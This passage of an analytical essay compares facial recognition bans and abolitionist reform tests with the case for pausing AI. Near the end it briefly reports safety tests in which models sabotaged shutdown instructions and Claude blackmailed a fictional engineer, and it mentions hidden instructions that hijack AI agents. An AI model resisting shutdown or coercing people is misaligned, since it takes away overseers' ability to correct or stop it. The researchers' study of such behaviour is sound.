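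Audits of facial recognition then helped make the case for a ban. Supervisor Aaron Peskin, who sponsored the ban, cited studies of errors on women and people of colour in his fact sheet, *"Stop Secret Surveillance Ordinance" & Facial Recognition Ban*. He said these errors increased the danger to communities that police already profiled. News coverage also connected audits to the ban, and CapRadio (2019) mentioned an MIT audit in its report on the vote.

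The law does not depend on the audits. In *Acquisition of Surveillance Technology* (2019), the San Francisco Board of Supervisors found that the danger facial recognition poses to civil rights and liberties "substantially outweighs" its "purported benefits", and that the technology would worsen racial injustice and threaten people's ability to live free of continuous government monitoring. The ordinance sets no maximum error rate, so a vendor could not avoid the ban by offering a perfect algorithm. The ACLU of Northern California's *Model Legislation for a Ban on Facial Recognition* includes the same finding for other cities to copy.

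San Francisco's campaigners therefore used evidence of errors to win a ban that would still make sense if facial recognition made none. An assembly member in Anchorage, Alaska, who voted for a ban in 2023 relied more on the technology's failures. Biometric Update's *The politics of facial recognition in the US still swings like pendulum* quotes him as saying that it "doesn't work", though he also objected that it infringed privacy. The first objection was already hard to defend, because the best algorithms of 2023 nearly always found the right person in high-quality photographs.

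The European Union's AI Act, whose prohibitions took effect in February 2025, also rests mainly on what accurate systems can do. It bans building face databases by indiscriminately scraping pictures from the internet or security cameras. It also bars police from using live facial recognition in public places except for listed purposes, such as finding abducted people, preventing terrorist attacks and locating suspects in serious crimes. The Act's preamble mentions biased errors, but also the feeling of constant surveillance and the risk that people will avoid protests.

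The Act's ban on most software that infers people's emotions at work or school depends more on accuracy, because legislators adopted it partly out of doubt about the software's scientific basis. Better evidence that the software worked would weaken the case for the ban, though employers' power over their staff would remain a reason for it.

### How the bans and company halts have fared

According to Biometric Update's *US cities weigh value of facial recognition for police*, about 18 American cities had banned police use of facial recognition by the end of 2020, and five more municipalities followed in 2021. After that, new bans nearly stopped, and New Orleans reversed its ban in July 2022.

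Some bans were also weaker than they sounded. The Markup's *Police say they can use facial recognition despite bans* (2021) examined 17 bans and found that officials in six cities, including Boston and Pittsburgh, acknowledged loopholes that let police get facial recognition results. Police can also ask a neighbouring force to run a search. Biometric Update's *Police in US cities that ban facial recognition* reports that officers in Austin, Texas, made 13 such requests to another department, some of which led to arrests. San Francisco's police also made requests, without success.

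San Francisco's ban was still law in 2026, but the city had narrowed it to city-issued software and devices. In March 2024 voters passed Proposition E, which loosened the rules on other police surveillance. 48 Hills' *What happened to SF's privacy culture?* (2026) reports that the campaign group Secure Justice is suing the city for violating the ban.

These setbacks came while the software was improving, which fits Walsh's warning, but fear of crime explains them better. 48 Hills blames a backlash against disorder during the pandemic, and the backlash continued after crime had fallen. *Abolition by Algorithm*, a law review article, describes a similar national change, in which liberal support for abolishing prisons and police collapsed in 2021 after homicides rose. Voters who think they are in danger may accept surveillance whether or not anyone has debiased it.

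Objections to police power can still succeed without evidence of errors. In November 2026, San Diego's council voted to remove the city's licence-plate readers and camera-equipped streetlights. Hindmon and Rusch (2026) report in *San Diego City Council votes to remove ALPR cameras and Smart Streetlights* that several members had changed their minds amid growing concern about privacy and abuse by police.

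The company halts of 2020 also don't fit the warning well. IBM, Microsoft and Amazon had all done badly in an audit, but Microsoft had closed most of the gap the audit exposed before it stopped selling to police. Walsh notes that Amazon and Microsoft were waiting for federal regulation, so better test results would not have met their stated condition. In 2021 Amazon extended its pause until further notice. IBM's withdrawal was less complete than it had sounded, since in 2023 it contracted to build a biometrics system for the Home Office that was to include face matching.

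Trying to reduce bias may even have given IBM a reason to leave facial recognition. Xiang (2024), in *Mirror, Mirror, on the Wall, Who's the Fairest of Them All?*, describes a varied collection of face photographs that IBM released so that researchers could check their models for bias. People sued IBM under an Illinois privacy law for using their faces without proper consent, and sued Microsoft and Google for using the collection. IBM withdrew it and soon afterwards announced that it was leaving facial recognition. The lawsuits made fairness work expensive, though Xiang does not show that they caused IBM to leave. Similar collections not promoted as a remedy for bias stayed online without lawsuits.

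### Would better-behaved AI weaken support for a pause?

The best test would be an experiment in which some people read about an AI failure, others read about a successful repair, and researchers compared their support for a pause. Polls give less direct evidence. The AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) reports a poll in which 1,007 likely American voters chose between pairs of policies. One of the policies was a temporary ban on more powerful AI, which would last until research proved such systems safe.

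| Proposed ban | Alternative offered | Chose the ban | Chose the alternative |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI more powerful than today's | No regulation | 63% | 17% |
| AI more powerful than today's | Mandatory safety standards | 21% | 66% |
| Local data centres | Data centres with no AI rules | 57% | 21% |
| Local data centres | Data centres with AI safeguards | 38% | 47% |

Support for a ban on more powerful AI was 42 points lower when the alternative was mandatory standards than when it was no regulation. Campaigners for a pause therefore have reason to worry that a credible fix would lose them votes. But this difference doesn't show that anyone changed their mind. A voter who likes standards best, a ban second and no regulation least would choose the ban over no regulation in the first row and standards over the ban in the second.

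The fix that voters preferred was one required by law, and they were much less willing to leave safety to the companies. They preferred government-led standards to company-led ones by 62 to 24 per cent. A company's announcement that it had aligned its latest model would presumably persuade fewer of them than a law would.

There is also no clear sign that the public has grown complacent as chatbots have improved. Public Citizen (2026) lists a poll from August 2023 in which 72 per cent of voters preferred to slow down AI development, and one from March 2026 in which 66 per cent of Americans agreed that it needed to slow down. The questions differed, so the lower figure is not good evidence that support fell. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that Americans were using AI more while liking it less. Bloomberg's *More Than Half of US Says AI Likely to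 Harm Them* (2026) reports that 55 per cent expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives, a higher share than a year earlier. Many of these people fear for jobs and education, and a model that did exactly what employers wanted might worry them more.

Knowing about AI's faults may make people more opposed to developing it. In a survey, the Future of Life Institute (2025) tested what Americans knew about AI, including whether it can deceive people or act to avoid being shut down. Those who scored well were more likely to see the risks of very advanced AI as good reasons not to develop it. But this may be because people who already worry about AI read more about it.

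Much of what the public knows about such faults comes from safety researchers. The AI Policy Institute cites controlled tests in which models sabotaged instructions to shut down, and Anthropic's own researchers reported that Claude would blackmail a fictional engineer. These tests can help campaigners for a pause, as the audits helped campaigners in San Francisco. But alignment research may also weaken the case for a pause, because training that removes the behaviour can make the test results look out of date.

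### Bans that end when the problem is solved

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute published a statement calling for a prohibition on superintelligence, meaning AI that is far better than people at almost all mental work. The prohibition would last until scientists broadly agreed that developers could build such a system safely and keep it under control, and until the public strongly supported building it. Unlike San Francisco's ban, this one has a condition for ending it that alignment research could help to meet.

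Supporters of such a ban need not oppose alignment research, but they have reason to fear a false claim that it has succeeded. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who called for a worldwide halt in a 2025 book, compared the current state of alignment to alchemy. If they are right, a company that claims to have solved the problem is probably mistaken, and a government could lift the ban too soon if it believes the company. Requiring broad agreement among scientists gives some protection, though scientists could also be wrong about a model whose faults are well hidden.

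Many abolitionists would not accept any such condition for facial recognition. *Frankenstein in the Pipeline* (2026) rejects the idea that people should need a machine-readable face to take part in society. The paper's aim is "not to perfect facial recognition, but to displace it", and it suggests that people who know someone could vouch for them instead. No accuracy test could answer this objection. The public debate may still depend on accuracy if most voters care about errors and few share the deeper objection.

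### Gorz's non-reformist reforms

Campaigners who want to abolish something have to decide which smaller changes to accept on the way. The Austrian-French philosopher André Gorz addressed this problem in *A Strategy for Labor*, first published in French in 1964. Engler and Engler (2021), in *André Gorz and the Path Between Reform and Revolution*, explain that he disagreed both with socialists who were waiting for a revolution and with those who thought elections and bargaining could fix capitalism's harms. He proposed "non-reformist reforms", which would improve workers' lives now and put them in a stronger position to win further changes. Such reforms start from what people need, even if the present system cannot easily provide it.

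Gorz thought the way people won a reform mattered as much as its content. Workers learn that they have power when they win a pay rise by a hard strike, but not when their employer gives them the same rise. His best example of a non-reformist reform was one that gave workers more control over production. He accepted that the system could absorb any victory, but thought movements had to take that risk because refusing every compromise would isolate them.

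Under his definition, the same reform can fall into either category. He wrote that a programme to build 500,000 homes could strengthen capitalism or weaken it, depending on who owned the land and who did the building. Ben Green applied the distinction to computing in *Data Science as Political Action* (2018) and judged that data scientists' proposals were almost entirely reformist because they sought to improve existing institutions. Debiasing a police database is an example of this kind of reform.

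Prison abolitionists turned Gorz's idea into more practical tests. Critical Resistance (2022), an American abolitionist group, asks whether a change reduces:

- funding for police
- the belief that police make people safer
- the tools, tactics and technology that police have
- the scale of policing

Body cameras fail every criterion because they cost money, give police another means of surveillance and make policing seem safe as long as it is well recorded. Limiting overtime pay and withdrawing from military-style training both pass.

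Stahly-Butts and Akbar (2022), in *Reforms for Radicals?*, also ask whether a reform shrinks the harmful system. They ask too whether it relies on different ways of organising society, moves power to the people most affected, repairs past harm, and improves those people's material conditions or at least does not worsen them. The last criterion makes it harder to defend leaving errors in place for political reasons. Someone jailed because of a false match is among the people most affected, and leaving the software faulty worsens that person's conditions.

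### Objections to the abolitionists' tests

*Reforming Abolition*, an article in the Michigan Law Review, objects that "non-reformist reform" is as hard to define as "abolition", and that the idea leads people to reject changes that would help those now suffering and to miss chances to organise them. Butler (2025) takes the opposing view in *The Reformist Trap*, a review of a long history of prison reform. Butler thinks centuries of failed reforms should have ended the fantasy that the right legal principle could make punishment humane.

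The law professor Youngjae Lee applies the dispute to AI in criminal justice. Some scholars want abolitionists to welcome AI that could reduce imprisonment, while critics expect it to bring biased surveillance and more jailing. Lee argues that abolitionists who treat reformists as agents of oppression may drive away allies and discourage progressives from taking part in policy decisions while governments are still working out what role AI should have.

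Lee's argument is strongest where a decision is still open and reformists could change it. Britain, for example, is writing a new law on police facial recognition, and someone who refuses to discuss accuracy standards may have less influence on the limits it sets. The argument is weaker where the government has already decided to expand the technology and only wants reformists to certify it. Abolitionists can also criticise a reform without accusing its supporters of bad faith.

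### Tests for alignment research

Alignment researchers have proposed their own tests, though few designed them with a ban in mind. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung would check how bad actors could use a method. Marks would ask whether every developer should have it. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute preferred to keep most of its results private.

*Safetywashing* (Ren and colleagues, 2024) measures how closely results on safety tests follow models' general capability. The researchers combined each model's scores on ordinary tests, in subjects such as mathematics and general knowledge, into one capability score, then calculated its correlation with the results of each safety test. The higher the correlation, the weaker a better result on that test is as evidence of progress in safety. The correlations came from models available in 2024, so researchers would need to recalculate them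 for newer ones.

The abolitionist and alignment tests can give different results for the same repair. The table applies both tests to the replacement algorithm for Britain's Police National Database, assuming it is as accurate as the Home Office says, and to the protection that Chen and colleagues' AI agents developed against hidden instructions.

| Question | Police search algorithm | Protection against hidden instructions |
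|---|---|---|
| Does it shrink the system or remove tools? | No, detectives get a better tool | No, AI agents become easier to sell |
| Does it help people already at risk? | Yes, fewer false suspects | Yes, attackers can hijack fewer agents |
| Could others misuse it? | Yes, to identify protesters | Perhaps, by making a criminal's agents harder to disrupt |
| Would you want everyone to have it? | Not a government that hunts dissidents | Probably, since it protects every user |
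| Would secrecy help? | Little, as rival vendors sell similar software | Little, as companies would look for their own fix |
| Is it more than a gain in general ability? | Only if gaps between groups shrink as well as total errors | Probably, since the extra training was brief and narrow |

Both repairs help people now but fail the abolitionists' main test. The protection against hidden instructions does better on Marks's question because it mostly stops outsiders from taking over other people's agents. But it could also speed up the sale of agents, which Marks's question does not cover. Another test would be whether research makes a pause easier to win or enforce.

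Some changes do better on the abolitionists' tests. Detroit's settlement with Robert Williams requires police to have independent evidence before a line-up and to review old cases, so it limits what they can do with a match and may repair past harm. But police keep the software, and a well-publicised safeguard could make the public more comfortable with its use.

Deleting photographs from a police database would go further, because it would reduce both errors and surveillance. At one false match per million comparisons, halving a database of 19 million photographs would cut the false matches in a search from about 19 to nine or ten on average. Police could also no longer use the database to identify people who had no photographs left in it. They would lose some correct leads, so a reformist would want to choose carefully which photographs to delete.

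For AI, the nearest equivalent may be research into ways to stop a system. In the AI Policy Institute's poll, 86 per cent of voters wanted a guaranteed off switch for the most powerful systems. The institute describes several places where a switch could operate, including the supply of specialised chips, access to a running model and the power to a data centre. Reliable controls on chips would help a government enforce a pause, whereas training a model to behave better would not. Chip controls would also give that government power over every developer that needed the chips, so Gorz's question about who gains control would apply to the off switch too.
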